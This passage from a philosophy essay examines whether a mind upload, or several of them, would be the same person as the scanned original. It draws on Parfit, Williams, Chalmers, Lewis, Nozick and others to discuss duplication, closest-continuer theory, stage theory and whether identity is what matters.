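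Swinburne has another argument that this something is a soul. It seems possible for Ana to continue to exist even if her body is destroyed. But nothing can continue to exist if no part of it does, so Ana must already have a part that is not bodily. Critics usually object to the claim that Ana could exist without her body. People can imagine water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible because of what water is. Likewise, if Ana is an organism, she cannot exist without her body, however easy that is to imagine. Swinburne therefore needs some other reason to think that she is not an organism. Some philosophers accept a further fact but not a soul. They hold that being the same person does not consist in anything else.

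Neither version settles what happened to Ana. Her soul may have ceased to exist when the scanner killed her, or gone somewhere else. It may have joined the upload two centuries later, in which case the upload is Ana. The upload may instead have a new soul and be a new person. Or it may have no soul, in which case it may not be conscious. If the file and the program determine what the upload does, it will behave the same way whichever of these is true. Philosophers who hold further-fact views disagree among themselves about such cases. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 33 per cent of them leaned towards saying that someone survives teletransportation, and 47 per cent towards saying that he dies.

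Swinburne thinks we can have some evidence about souls. He treats memory and continuity of the brain as evidence that someone is the same person, though not as what makes them the same person. The two kinds of evidence agree in ordinary life, but they conflict in Ana's case because the upload has her memories and none of her brain. We have no past cases of such a conflict to show which is the better guide.

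Reductionists believe that a person's existence just consists in facts about bodies, brains and mental lives. Parfit, a reductionist, allowed that there could have been good evidence for souls. If people regularly remembered the lives of strangers who died long ago, and archaeologists confirmed the details, we might conclude that something other than a brain had carried the memories. No such evidence has turned up, and brain damage alters memory and character much as we would expect if only the brain carried them. Another worry, which goes back to Locke, is that if a soul can change without any change in what someone remembers, Ana might have had a new one every morning of her life without noticing. A believer in souls can answer that the change would still matter enormously, because it would determine who was in pain. But souls then raise the same doubt about surviving a night's sleep as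 Gäb's minimal self does, except that the brain persists through the night.

Parfit also imagined a long series of possible operations. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of Ana's cells with copies of another woman's. They replace slightly more in each later case, until in the last nothing of Ana's remains and the patient is exactly like the other woman. The patient is clearly Ana at the start of the series but not at the end. Anyone who insists that there is always a definite answer to whether the patient is Ana must believe that, somewhere in the series, replacing a few more cells means the patient is no longer her, and that nobody could ever find out where. Swinburne can accept this, since a soul is either present or absent. Parfit thought it much more plausible that the cases in the middle have no hidden answer. A reductionist can say the same about Ana and the upload, as Parfit did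 about the club that starts meeting again.

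## What happens to survival when a scan is run more than once

An AI that holds Ana's file can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. So far she has had only one upload, and on the psychological view she had a good chance of surviving as that upload. If there are two, the same view has a logical problem, and every well-known solution has some odd consequence.

In *Problems of the Self*, Williams (1973) reprints a story he first published in the 1950s about a man named Charles, who wakes up one morning with a new character and claims to remember a different life. As far as historians can check, everything he says fits the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert on the same morning. The brothers couldn't both be Fawkes, because he would then be in two places at once, and nothing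 would justify choosing one brother over the other. Williams thinks we should say that both men have mysteriously become like Fawkes, and he asks why we should say anything different about Charles if only Charles had changed.

A psychological theorist could answer that nothing connects Charles's apparent memories to Fawkes's brain, so there was no real continuity. Another of Williams's examples avoids this answer and is very close to Ana's case. A device stores all the information in a man's brain while doctors repair it, then puts the information back. Williams accepts that the man still remembers his past and is still the same person, even if the repairs require a new brain. But if the device could put the information into a new brain in a new body, it could also "print off" several people.

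### Why two uploads cannot both be Ana

Suppose the AI runs Ana's file on two servers at the same time. One upload, East, wakes in a virtual room overlooking a harbour, and the other, West, wakes in one overlooking a forest. They are two beings, since East can sleep while West is awake, and the AI can delete one without affecting the other.

Identity is symmetric, which means that if A is B, then B is A. It is also transitive, as Reid's objection to Locke assumed. It follows that East and West can't both be Ana:

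1. Suppose that East is Ana and West is Ana.
2. By symmetry, Ana is West.
3. East is Ana and Ana is West, so by transitivity East is West.

Ana cannot be both East and West, because East is not West. Both have exactly the same relation to her, so it is hard to see how she could be one rather than the other. Someone who believes in souls can say that her soul went to one server and that we may never know which. Everyone else seems to have to say that she is neither.

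The proof does not cover the case where the AI runs only East. For that we need a further premise, which Harold Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, calls the "Only x and y principle". It implies that whether East is Ana can depend only on facts about Ana, East and the relations between them. Those facts are the same whether or not West is running, so if East is not Ana when West is running, East is not Ana when running alone either. Ana would then never survive as an upload, even if someone ran her file only once.

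Williams thought his argument supported the view that a person can't survive without bodily continuity. An obvious reply is that a body could also divide in two, as an amoeba does. Williams answers that tracing such a body's history would reveal the split, and that a body produced by splitting has a different past from one that never split. East's past, by contrast, is the same whether or not West exists.

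Noonan finds a gap in this answer. Suppose surgeons destroy half of Ana's brain and transplant the other half into a new body, along with her memories and character. Anyone who thinks people go where their brains go will probably say that she has survived. Now suppose that instead of destroying the first half, the surgeons transplant it into a third body. What happens to the other half may be exactly the same as before. Theories that tie people to their brains therefore have the same problem, and Parfit adds a rule against branching to both his physical and his psychological criteria of identity.

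### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers turns the problem into an argument against surviving a destructive scan. A machine scans Dave without harming him, and a computer runs the result. BioDave has the original body, and DigiDave is the upload. The argument is:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, then DigiDave is not Dave in destructive uploading.
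3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Premise 1 is plausible because we would naturally say that BioDave still owns Dave's house and is still married to Dave's wife, and that this is because BioDave is Dave. Premise 2 applies the Only x and y principle. The machine records the same information whether or not BioDave is destroyed, so if DigiDave is somebody else while BioDave is alive, destroying BioDave should not change that.

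Anyone who thinks Dave can survive destructive uploading has to reject one of the premises. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat nondestructive uploading as a kind of fission, in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. He admits this raises awkward questions about whether DigiDave has an equal right to the house.

The usual argument that the upload is someone else is that "you" would still be looking out of your old eyes after the scan. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, thinks this is circular. After the scan there are two people, one who looks out of the old eyes and thinks the procedure failed, and one who looks at a virtual room and thinks it worked. Calling only one of them "you" assumes the answer. The person in the old body also seems to have stayed in the same place, but that doesn't help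 the argument. Nobody thinks a child's identity is at risk when a parent carries her asleep from car to bed, or that a person's is when a virtual reality headset makes her feel that she is suddenly in another body.

Wiley is right that neither person's impressions can settle the matter. A better reason for accepting premise 1 is that BioDave has Dave's living brain and DigiDave does not. Someone who thinks this difference matters is not arguing in a circle, though they still have to defend the claim.

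Wiley and Koene add that gradual replacement could also, in principle, leave the original brain intact. They conclude that the mere possibility of duplication is not evidence of whether a procedure preserves identity. Their argument shows that scanning is no worse than gradual replacement in this respect, but the possibility of duplication may be a problem for both.

### Ruling out rivals

The simplest solution is to keep Parfit's no-branching clause. Suppose a scan kills Ana and an AI later runs the file. Under this rule, if the AI runs the file once, the upload is Ana. If it runs two copies, East and West, at the same time, Ana ceased to exist when the scan killed her, and the copies are two new people with her memories.

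It is odd that Ana should survive if her scan is run once but not if it is run twice. Suppose a careful operator runs the scan on a second machine in case the first breaks down. If this counts as a second run, the operator has ended Ana's life by taking a precaution.

Suppose the AI runs Ana's file once and then again 50 years later, while the early upload is still running. Williams points out in a footnote that a condition of uniqueness can be tensed or timeless. If it is tensed, the early upload is Ana for as long as it has no rival. It stops being Ana when the late upload wakes, although nothing happens to it then and it may never find out about the late upload. If the AI then deletes the late upload, the early one presumably becomes Ana again. Williams thinks a criterion of identity must be wrong if we can turn someone into Ana just by removing a rival.

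If the condition is timeless, a rival at any time rules out the early upload, so it was never Ana. Everyone may have believed for 50 years that Ana was back, and they were wrong because of a second run that had not yet happened. As long as the file exists, nobody can be sure that Ana survived, even if it has been run only once, because someone might run it again in a million years. The safest thing the AI could do for her would be to start the upload and destroy every copy of the file, but it is hard to believe that a person's survival could depend on destroying her backups.

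Under a different rule, only the first upload to wake would be Ana. Williams discusses a similar rule for a man who vanishes and an exactly similar man who later appears. Under that rule, they are the same man only if the newcomer is the first person to occupy the place the other man left. This guarantees at most one candidate, but once a long time has passed, it seems arbitrary to give that place such importance. Waking first seems just as arbitrary, and it would not single out East or West, since they wake together.

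The clause has its worst result if Ana is still alive. Suppose the AI scans her harmlessly in her sleep and runs the file on another continent. The woman who wakes up and the upload are both psychologically continuous with the Ana who went to sleep. Taken literally, the clause implies that neither of them is Ana and that she ceased to exist overnight. Hardly anyone would accept this, and the obvious remedy is to let one candidate have a better claim than another.

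### The closest continuer

On Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, as Noonan explains it, a later being is Ana if it continues her closely enough and no other being continues her as closely. Closeness depends on continuity in space and time and on how far the later being's qualities develop causally from hers. For people, psychological continuity counts for a great deal. A single upload would be Ana if it was close enough. If the scan were run twice, the two uploads, East and West, would tie, so neither would be Ana. If the original woman is still alive, she has Ana's brain as well as her memories, so she continues Ana more closely than the upload does. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, defends the theory because it allows people to survive a destructive scan and because, Brown thinks, it handles cases such as partial brain transplants better than its competitors do.

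If the second run starts 50 years after the first, the late upload matches the woman the AI scanned almost perfectly when it starts, whereas the early upload has had 50 years to change. If we asked only which of them was closer to that woman at that point, Ana would seem to jump from the early upload to the late one. Noonan mentions that a full statement of the theory has to allow for continuers that exist in between. A natural way to do this is to trace Ana step by step, asking at each step what most closely continues the person she has been so far. The early upload is then still Ana, and the late upload is someone new.

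But this creates a problem for a case Chalmers describes, in which people make a series of uploads from a frozen brain and eventually revive the brain itself. He suggests that an optimist about uploading might see this as fission, while a pessimist might think that only the revived person is the original. If we trace the person step by step, neither seems right, because the first upload took over the person's identity when it woke, and whoever wakes up in the original brain is a new person.

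Nozick also considered a "global" version of the theory, which favours candidates that last longer. He thought it unfair that someone could be "doomed by an echo of his former self". Suppose the AI scans Ana harmlessly on Monday, starts the upload that evening and shoots her on Tuesday. The upload runs for a thousand years. On the "local" version I have been describing, Ana dies on Tuesday.

On the global version, the upload may have been Ana since Monday evening because it lasts much longer than the woman the AI shoots. That woman would then be somebody else, who has existed for less than a day. She would be just as frightened, and it is hard to believe that the upload's long future could make her wrong about who she was.

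### Two people all along

The philosopher David Lewis keeps the Only x and y principle by denying that there was ever just one person. On his view, a person is a whole history, made up of stages that are connected in the right way. Two such histories include Ana's childhood, and one continues as East and the other as West. They are different people who shared a body and every thought until the scan. Both survive, and neither's survival depends on the other's failure. Line 1 of the proof is wrong because "Ana" does not name a single person.

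The obvious objection is that only one person was in Ana's chair. Lewis answers that we don't always count by strict identity. Someone who walks across a stretch of tarmac shared by two numbered roads will say she has crossed one road. Likewise, we count one person in the chair because the two people share everything at that time. Noonan, who defends a version of this view, adds that counting this way makes sense because we don't know the future and rarely need to.

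The number of people in the chair when Ana is scanned depends on how many times the scan is run, even if that happens centuries later. If an AI runs it a million times, a million people were in the chair. If the AI runs it twice, 50 years apart, both people were there from the start, and one spends 50 years longer in the archive. If the AI runs it once while Ana is still alive, two people were in the chair, and one stays in the body while the other wakes up in the computer.

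It is also unclear what Ana could hope for. Suppose she knows before the scan that the AI will delete West after a minute, and she thinks, "Let me be the one by the harbour." Both people think this, and one of them will get what she wants. But they share a mind until the scan, and nothing in it could make the wish about one of them and not the other.

### Stages and counterparts

Theodore Sider's stage theory also divides lives into stages, but "Ana" refers to her present stage rather than a whole history. "Ana will wake by the harbour" is true if a later stage that is suitably connected to her present one, called a counterpart, wakes by the harbour. She has one counterpart there and another by the forest, so the one person in the chair will wake by the harbour and will also wake by the forest. The same applies to runs 50 years apart and to a run while she is still alive.

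The proof does not apply, because "East was Ana" now describes a relation between different stages, and one stage can have many counterparts. East and West can have the same past without being the same person, much as two sisters can have the same mother.

A drawback of Sider's stage theory is that nobody is numerically identical to anyone who existed a moment ago. Ana after lunch is only a counterpart of Ana before lunch. Sider can say that ordinary survival never consisted in anything more, so she loses nothing. But someone who hoped that she herself would still be there may feel that he has changed the meaning of "survive". Stages are also awkward to count over time. To say how many people sat in the chair today, we couldn't count stages. We would have to count something like whole histories, and Ana belongs to two of those.

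Stage theory and Lewis's view deal only with duplication. Neither explains why a stage of a living woman and a stage of a computer program should be connected in the way survival requires. Someone who thinks a person needs a continuous brain to survive can accept either theory and still deny that East or West is Ana.

### Branching identity

Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley defend branching identity, the view that a person can continue in more than one stream of consciousness. Wiley compares this to mitosis, in which a cell divides into two and neither is the original or the copy. On this view, East and West continue Ana equally. So do an early upload and a late one, even though the late one lacks the early one's 50 years of experience. If Ana is alive, she and the upload have equal claims to be the person who went to sleep.

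If "continue" means numerical identity, the proof rules this out. Wiley avoids the contradiction by treating people as types, and *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the type-token distinction for the same purpose. For Wiley, East and West start as two tokens of one type and become different types as soon as their experiences differ. Each descends from Ana in the same way, but descent is not identity. A cell that divides, for example, is not identical to either cell it produces. Branching identity then looks very similar to the fission reply that Chalmers borrows from Parfit. Its most distinctive claim is that the living body gives Ana no advantage over the upload, but it gives people who think her brain matters no reason to accept that.

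The table assumes that the uploads are conscious and that Ana could survive a scan if there were no duplicates.

| View | One run | Two runs started together | Second run 50 years later | Run while Ana is alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-branching clause | The upload is Ana, but on the timeless reading only if nobody ever runs the file again | Neither upload is Ana | The early upload stops being Ana when the late one wakes, or never was Ana | Neither the woman nor the upload is Ana |
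| Closest continuer theory | The upload is Ana | Neither is Ana, because they tie | The early upload is Ana, if we trace her step by step | The woman is Ana, at least on the local version |
| Lewis's shared bodies | The upload is Ana | Two people shared her body, and both survive | Two people shared her body, and one waits longer to wake | Two people shared her body, and one stays in it |
| Stage theory | Ana will be the upload | Ana will be each upload | Ana will be each upload | Ana will be both the woman and the upload |
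| Branching identity | The upload continues Ana | Both continue her equally | Both continue her equally | The woman and the upload continue her equally |

### Whether a distant computer could end Ana's life

The no-branching clause and the closest continuer theory both make Ana's survival depend on things that have nothing to do with her. Suppose East's server is on Earth and West's is in orbit around Neptune, and no signal ever passes between them. East wakes, looks at the harbour and asks about the robots, and everything on Earth happens the same way whether or not West starts. If a blown fuse stops West from starting, both views imply that East is Ana and she has survived. If West does start, they imply that Ana is dead and East is someone else with her memories.

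Some facts about people can depend on distant events. Noonan uses Peter Geach's example of Socrates, who becomes shorter than Theaetetus because Theaetetus grows. Geach calls this a "mere Cambridge" change, since nothing happens to Socrates himself. A politician can lose popularity in the same way while asleep. But being alive does not seem to depend on distant events in this way, and it is hard to accept that Ana could die through a mere Cambridge change.

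Defenders of these theories can point to the ship of Theseus. Suppose Theseus replaces his ship's planks one at a time, and a rival collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Most people would say the repaired ship is the original. But if Theseus had taken his ship apart and someone had later reassembled it, most people would say the result was the original. So whether a reassembled ship is the original seems to depend on whether a repaired ship also exists, and the same may be true of people.

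Noonan explains these judgments differently, in a way similar to Lewis's. On his account, two ships shared the same planks at the beginning, and what happens later determines which of them we were calling "the ship of Theseus". The rival ship affects only the use of the name. This explanation requires believing in two ships, but it means the example does not show that identity itself depends on rivals.

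David Wiggins has a further objection to theories that compare candidates. They seem to let us point at East and say that East would have been Ana if West had not started. But nothing could have been a different thing from what it is. Nozick can avoid saying this because he thinks the candidates are stages, not people. The same stages on Earth would belong to Ana if West never started, and to a new person if it did. If West had never started, that new person would not have been Ana, because she would not have existed.

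Noonan thinks this is no better. We could tell East that it was lucky the fuse held near Neptune. Otherwise East would never have existed, even though a being with the same thoughts would have been looking at the same harbour. He considers this absurd enough to refute the theory. Its defenders might reply that only the description is absurd. If West had not started, nobody would have been missing from the room, because Ana would have been there in East's place.

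Parfit's more radical reply is that we find it absurd for Ana's survival to depend on a fuse near Neptune only because we assume it matters enormously whether East is Ana. If East's relation to her contains everything she had reason to care about, whether or not West exists, then whether East is Ana is a fairly trivial fact, and a trivial fact can depend on a distant fuse. This reply relies on his argument that identity is not what matters.

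## Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters

It is easier to accept that a distant fuse decides whether East is Ana if nothing important depends on whether East is Ana. Parfit's main argument that identity is not what matters uses brain transplants instead of uploads, so people who doubt that a computer could be conscious can still accept its premises.

The argument is about self-interested concern, which includes fear as well as hope. If Ana's relation to an upload contains what matters, and the AI is going to torture the upload, she has reason to dread the torture as she would her own. Most people think they have this kind of reason to dread tomorrow's pain because the pain will be theirs, but Parfit disagrees. He imagines caring so much about future Tuesdays that he would choose severe pain on any other day over mild pain on a Tuesday. That a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason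 to care more about it, and he asks whether the fact that it will be his is a better reason.

### One transplant or two

Some people have lost the use of half their brain through a stroke or injury and changed little psychologically. Parfit supposes that each half of a brain could support a full mental life. Applied to Ana, his argument is:

1. If surgeons destroyed one half of Ana's brain and transplanted the other into a new body, the person who woke up would be Ana.
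2. Her relation to that person would therefore contain everything that matters in survival.
3. If surgeons transplanted both halves into different bodies, neither of the people who woke up would be Ana.
4. Ana's relation to each of these two people would be the same, in itself, as her relation to the one person in the single transplant.
5. Whether a relation contains what matters depends only on the relation itself, not on what happens to anyone else.
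6. Therefore, after the double transplant, Ana's relation to each person would contain everything that matters, although neither would be Ana.
7. Therefore, identity is not what matters.

Parfit defends premise 1 by pointing out that Ana would survive a whole-brain transplant and would also survive with half a brain. Olson would reject premise 1 because he thinks that no animal goes with its transplanted brain. Premise 3 follows from the proof that East and West cannot both be Ana and the lack of any reason to choose one over the other. Parfit does not state premise 5 separately, but Olson notes that Parfit's arguments presuppose it.

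One objection is that Ana is missing after the double transplant. Parfit replies that this is not a real absence, because each person has half her brain and all her memories, exactly as in the single transplant. The only reason we can't call either of them Ana is that there are two of them.

Parfit compares this to a community where every birth produces twins, and where children suffer psychological damage if their twin dies. People there believe that having a twin matters greatly. Then some mothers have triplets. None of these children has a twin, but it would be silly for their parents to be upset, because what mattered was having at least one sibling. Similarly, he thinks, what matters is that at least one future person will be continuous with Ana.

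The comparison has the same weakness as his example of the artificial eye. The parents wanted twins for the sake of something that triplets also provide, whereas Ana may want to go on existing for its own sake. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison. Anyone who thinks that identity is what matters has to say that the double transplant is as bad for Ana as dying on the operating table, and that the surgeons could have saved her by destroying one half of her brain instead of transplanting it.

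### The Branch-Line Case

Parfit's traveller to Mars has used the teletransporter many times. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars by video. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within a few days. His healthy replica tries to console him. The replica loves the traveller's wife, will help bring up his children, and can finish the book he is writing.

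Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. He thinks the replica is clearly someone else, because the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself and will live for another forty years after the traveller's heart attack. Even so, he says that the traveller should regard having a replica as "about as good as ordinary survival", rather than almost as bad as ordinary death.

In *A Response*, Parfit admits that he finds this hard to believe. He adds that the claim works in reverse, so ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. People assume they have a specially close relation to themselves tomorrow, which the traveller does not have to his replica. Parfit thinks nobody ever has such a relation. When he convinces himself of this, he feels less direct concern about his future, such as fear of pain. His derivative concern, such as wanting to live to protect the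 people he loves, stays the same.

The fission argument does not fully support Parfit's verdict. Two future people will remember the traveller's life up to the moment he presses the button, much as in the double transplant. But the replica will never remember what the traveller does on Earth after the scan. By the time the traveller learns about his heart, no future person will be connected in the usual way to the thoughts he has then.

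Parfit answers with the example of some sleeping pills, which leave people awake for an hour but prevent them from later remembering the second half of it. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, quotes Parfit's description of someone in that second half-hour, who is on a "psychological branch-line" that will end when he falls asleep. Hardly anyone would think this person is about to suffer something like death. If he isn't, Parfit thinks, neither is the traveller, who will lose only a few days of memories.

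If the AI scanned Ana harmlessly and shot her the next day, Parfit could say the same to her. She might answer that the person who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain, but she will not wake up. The comparison will persuade her only if she already thinks keeping the same brain doesn't matter.

### Whether Relation R needs a brain

In both transplants, living brain tissue carries Ana's psychology to the people who wake up. Someone could therefore accept the whole fission argument and think that what matters is psychological continuity caused by a surviving brain, which Ana would not have with her upload. Parfit thinks what matters is Relation R, his name for psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. To include Ana's upload, he needs the further claim that any cause can be the right kind.

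Parfit supports this view with another pair of operations. A patient's brain cells all have a defect that will eventually kill him, and surgeons have made healthy replicas of them. They could replace a hundredth of his brain in each of 100 operations, or they could remove all the old parts and then insert all the new ones in a single operation. If a person lasts only as long as his brain does, the patient survives the 100 operations but not the single one. Yet he ends up with the same new cells either way. The only difference is whether the surgeons alternate between removing and inserting. Parfit thinks this difference can't matter in itself, and concludes that it doesn't matter if the patient ceases to exist because of it.

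Weber would say that the order of the steps determines whether new parts have time to integrate with old ones. That may well explain why only the gradual procedure preserves the same brain. But Parfit could accept this explanation and still ask why the patient should care, given how alike the two results are.

Parfit directs a similar argument at people who think a person is a body. A paralysed man has an identical twin who is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons offer to graft the man's head onto his brother's body. If people are bodies, the man will die and his brother will wake up with false beliefs about who he is. But the man's death would consist only in a different heart and lungs keeping his brain alive. Parfit thinks the man should accept the operation, because being cured of paralysis matters far more than that.

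An animalist can accept this reasoning without giving up animalism. She could say that the robots killed Ana and that the upload is a new person, but that Ana still got most of what she wanted from survival, because someone will remember her childhood, miss her family and carry on with her plans. Animalism is about when an organism ceases to exist, and an animalist does not have to believe that self-interested concern depends on the same organism continuing to exist.

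Parfit's examples, however, involve a living brain, whereas Ana's upload does not. The head graft preserves a living brain, and the single operation puts a new one in the patient's own head. Someone who thinks experiences belong to particular brains may think it matters in itself whether the brain worrying about a future pain is the one that will feel it.

Gustafsson argues more systematically that the cause matters. If Relation R has to run forward in time, from earlier experiences to later memories of them, then someone in the last half-hour before the sleeping pill works has no such relation to the person who will wake up tomorrow. Learning that the pill was a sleeping pill would be just as bad for her as learning that it was a deadly poison, which is absurd. If the relation can instead run backwards and then forwards again, she is connected to tomorrow's person through her memories from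 before she took the pill. But then the two people who exist after the double transplant are connected to each other in the same way, through Ana. *Fission, sameness, and survival* calls this "interbranch survival". Each would have self-interested reasons to worry about the other's toothache, which is also hard to believe.

Gustafsson assumes at first that only memories count as connections. If beliefs and desires count too, the woman who took the pill has many connections to tomorrow's person, who will wake up with her opinions and character. Gustafsson argues that anyone who counts them must still restrict what can cause the connections, or trivial causal links will count as well. On this view, no plausible account of what matters can be purely psychological, and continuity of the brain has to play some part.

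Parfit's wording suggests a way to accept this without denying that Ana's relation to her upload contains what matters. In one passage, he says what matters is a future person who is psychologically continuous with him "and/or" has enough of his brain. If either condition is sufficient, the woman who took the pill has what matters because she keeps her brain. The relation between the two people with half a brain each doesn't contain what matters, because they share no brain tissue and neither will remember the other's experiences. Ana's relation to her upload does, because the upload remembers her life up to the scan.

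This solution seems to conflict with Parfit's verdict on the Branch-Line Case. The dying traveller shares no brain with his replica, and the replica will not remember the traveller's last days. If what matters requires either a shared brain or those memories, the traveller does not have it, and Parfit is wrong. It would also follow that Ana has what matters if the scan kills her, but not if she wakes up unharmed and the AI shoots her a day later. That distinction seems odd, though in the second case Ana has a day of fear that no one will ever remember.

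### Olson and the kidnappers

Olson considers whether uploading could be as good as survival even if nobody can move into a computer. He imagines that kidnappers will scan his brain without damaging it, run the file, and then torture either the man with his body or the upload, whichever he chooses. If uploading preserves what matters, he should have no selfish reason to prefer one to the other. But he would much rather they tortured the upload, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish, he would not care about the upload at all.

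In Olson's other example, criminals can scan people remotely without their noticing. He would be far more worried to learn that they might torture the man who wakes up in his bed tomorrow than that they might scan him tonight and torture the resulting upload. He concludes that uploading probably does not preserve what matters, but allows that his reactions may be mistaken.

Most people would probably react as he does. Parfit would say that they are still influenced by the belief in a specially close relation to their future selves. The examples also make it natural to imagine the outcome from inside the living body, and someone who imagined waking up as the upload might choose differently. A preference for saving the man with the body does not show that the upload does not matter. Ana has no living body to compare with her upload, so if the AI is going to torture it, nobody with a better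 claim to be her would suffer instead.

Perhaps an upload gives someone what matters only if the original body does not survive. Olson knows of no philosopher who has held this view. It would conflict with premise 5, because Ana's reasons to care about the upload would depend on what happened to somebody else. Olson says none of Parfit's critics have questioned that premise, but Ernest Sosa, at least, seems to have done so. According to Weir's *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), Sosa thinks we should value psychological continuity only when it does not branch, even if this means treating a second upload as a disaster.

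### Lewis on what people can want

Lewis thought that Parfit's view and common sense could both be right. If two people shared Ana's body all along, then psychological continuity with a future person always comes with the survival of someone who was in the chair. Parfit objected that the survivor may be the wrong person. Suppose again that the AI runs Ana's file twice and deletes West after a minute. Before the scan, the person who will be West wants to survive. Her thoughts at that time are continuous with East's for many years, but she stops existing when West is deleted.

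Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that she could not have wanted exactly that, since neither person can have a wish of her own before the scan. They can have only a plural desire, either the weak desire that at least one of them survives or the strong desire that both do. In this case only the weak desire is satisfied. If the strong desire were the important one, even East would have failed to get what she wanted, although she clearly has what matters.

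Lewis tests this on the "survival insurance" in a novel by Justin Leiber. Technicians record your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If the scheme would satisfy you, or if only the new body bothers you, Lewis thinks your desire to survive is mainly the weak one.

Lewis's reply preserves less of common sense than he hoped. Someone who buys the insurance and later bleeds to death at the roadside may take little comfort in knowing that another person who shared her past will live on. Weir reports that Lewis conceded that, in such cases, a person can rationally want someone in the future to be continuous with her, but cannot rationally want that person to be her. This is very close to Parfit's original claim.

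### Johnston and ordinary concern

Mark Johnston accepts that Ana should care about both people after a double transplant, but he denies that this tells us much about ordinary life. People normally care about their own futures because those futures are theirs. Splitting in two is so strange that Ana can reasonably extend this concern to two people who are not her, but we need not conclude that identity never matters.

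Weir replies that people who hope to be uploaded are interested in exactly these strange cases. So is Ana, but it isn't clear that Johnston's concession covers her. In the double transplant, either recipient would have been Ana if the other half of her brain had been discarded, so it is natural for her concern to extend to both. If Ana could never survive as an upload, even when the AI runs her file only once, it is less obvious why her concern should extend to the upload.

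Johnston also attacks the principle behind the example of the 100 operations. Parfit argues that if one fact just consists in some others, only those others can matter. Johnston thinks those others can also matter because of the first fact. For example, the order of the surgeons' steps matters because it determines whether the patient lives. He adds that if everything consists in facts about particles, and no such fact matters in itself, Parfit's principle implies that nothing matters.

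Parfit answers that he has a closer relation in mind. If we know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and we know what "copse" means, we can work out that there is a copse on the hill, but we learn nothing more about the hill by doing so. He thinks that facts about personal identity follow from facts about bodies and minds in the same way, whereas nobody could work out the important facts about a person just from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English. This seems a good answer to the point about particles, but the main disagreement remains. Johnston can agree that life and death consist in more basic facts and still think that those facts matter because of what they add up to.

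Sosa gives an example in Johnston's favour. Suppose someone loves cubes but has no interest in solids with six square faces, and then learns that these are the same thing. She should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir counters with the example of someone who values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is just violet quartz, she may reasonably lose interest. Which example is the better comparison depends on why people valued identity. If they valued it because they believed in something like a soul, they resemble the person who valued amethyst for its supposed magic. Someone who wanted to go on living without ever believing in a further fact has not discovered that their desire rested on a false belief of this kind.

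### Wolf on caring about people

Susan Wolf objected in 1986 that our interest in people is not an interest in Relation R. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) quotes her reading of Parfit, which is that we should care about ourselves and each other only to the degree that Relation R connects our parts. This would be a strange way to love someone, since a father who expects his daughter to forget most of her childhood does not care less about her adult life for that reason.

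Anomaly replies that Parfit claims only that it can be rational to care less about one's future when the connections are weaker, not that it is irrational to care just as much. This answers the complaint that Parfit's view is too demanding, but Wolf's main point does not depend on that complaint. Ana's sister may want Ana back, rather than somebody who is connected to Ana in the right ways.

Even so, Wolf's point is hard to apply to an upload. If the sister talked to it for a year, she might come to love it as Ana, or as a different person with Ana's memories. The ordinary habit of caring about people developed in circumstances where nobody had to choose between these attitudes.

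In a related objection, Christine Korsgaard accepts much of Parfit's metaphysics but argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one continuing agent, because friendships and careers take time and each person has one life to lead. Anomaly points out that a friendship or a project may need only a few years of continuity. Korsgaard's argument may also support the upload's case more than she intended, since the upload would have Ana's unfinished plans and have to decide what to do about them.

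### A dilemma for people who want to be uploaded

Transhumanists hope to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology, and many look forward to uploading. Weir argues that their reason for wanting it conflicts with their reason for thinking it would work. They want to escape death and enjoy a much better life. This assumes that it matters a great deal whether the person who enjoys that life is them, and Weir agrees with Parfit that it could matter so much only if identity is a further fact. But transhumanists think uploading would work because they believe a person consists in certain psychological or physical patterns, so that there is no further fact.

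Transhumanists could accept that identity depends on a further fact, beyond the physical and psychological ones, and hope that it carries over to the simulation. Weir sees no reason to expect this. Some transhumanists suggest that a superintelligent AI could find out whether it does, but extra computing power would not help if the physical and psychological facts leave the answer open. Transhumanists could instead stop caring about their own survival and value psychological continuity for its own sake. Weir is not drawn to the idea of leaving digital replicas to posterity, and suspects that many transhumanists would feel the same.

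The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who promises that uploading will defeat death, but less so for someone who only wants to know whether uploading is worth having. Parfit argues that being replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right that there is no further fact, then ordinary survival never involved one either, but few people who come to believe this stop saving for old age. Whatever reason they still have to provide for their future would also be a reason to welcome an upload, though they would have to accept that both ordinary survival and uploading matter less than they used to think.

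### What Parfit does not claim

Parfit's view allows that death can be bad, though readers sometimes take him to be saying that it is harmless. He found death less depressing once he described it as the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones. He also thought someone could defend what he called the Extreme Claim, that without a further fact nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future. But Anomaly explains that Parfit preferred the Moderate Claim, that Relation R can give people such a reason. On that view, death is bad for Ana if nobody is R-related to her afterwards. The race ending of *AI 2027* leaves open whether anyone will ever run the scans. If no one does, the victims have lost what mattered as completely as if the robots had never scanned their brains.

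Parfit's argument also does not show that the upload is Ana. He says that the replica in the Branch-Line Case is not the traveller. When discussing the 100 operations, he assumes for the sake of argument that a replica would never be the original, and still concludes that this does not matter. His view therefore gives little support to *AI 2027*'s suggestion that only a few people died. Someone who accepted Parfit's view could say that nearly everyone died, but that this would be much less bad for them if somebody later ran their scans.

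## A long gap between the scan and the first run

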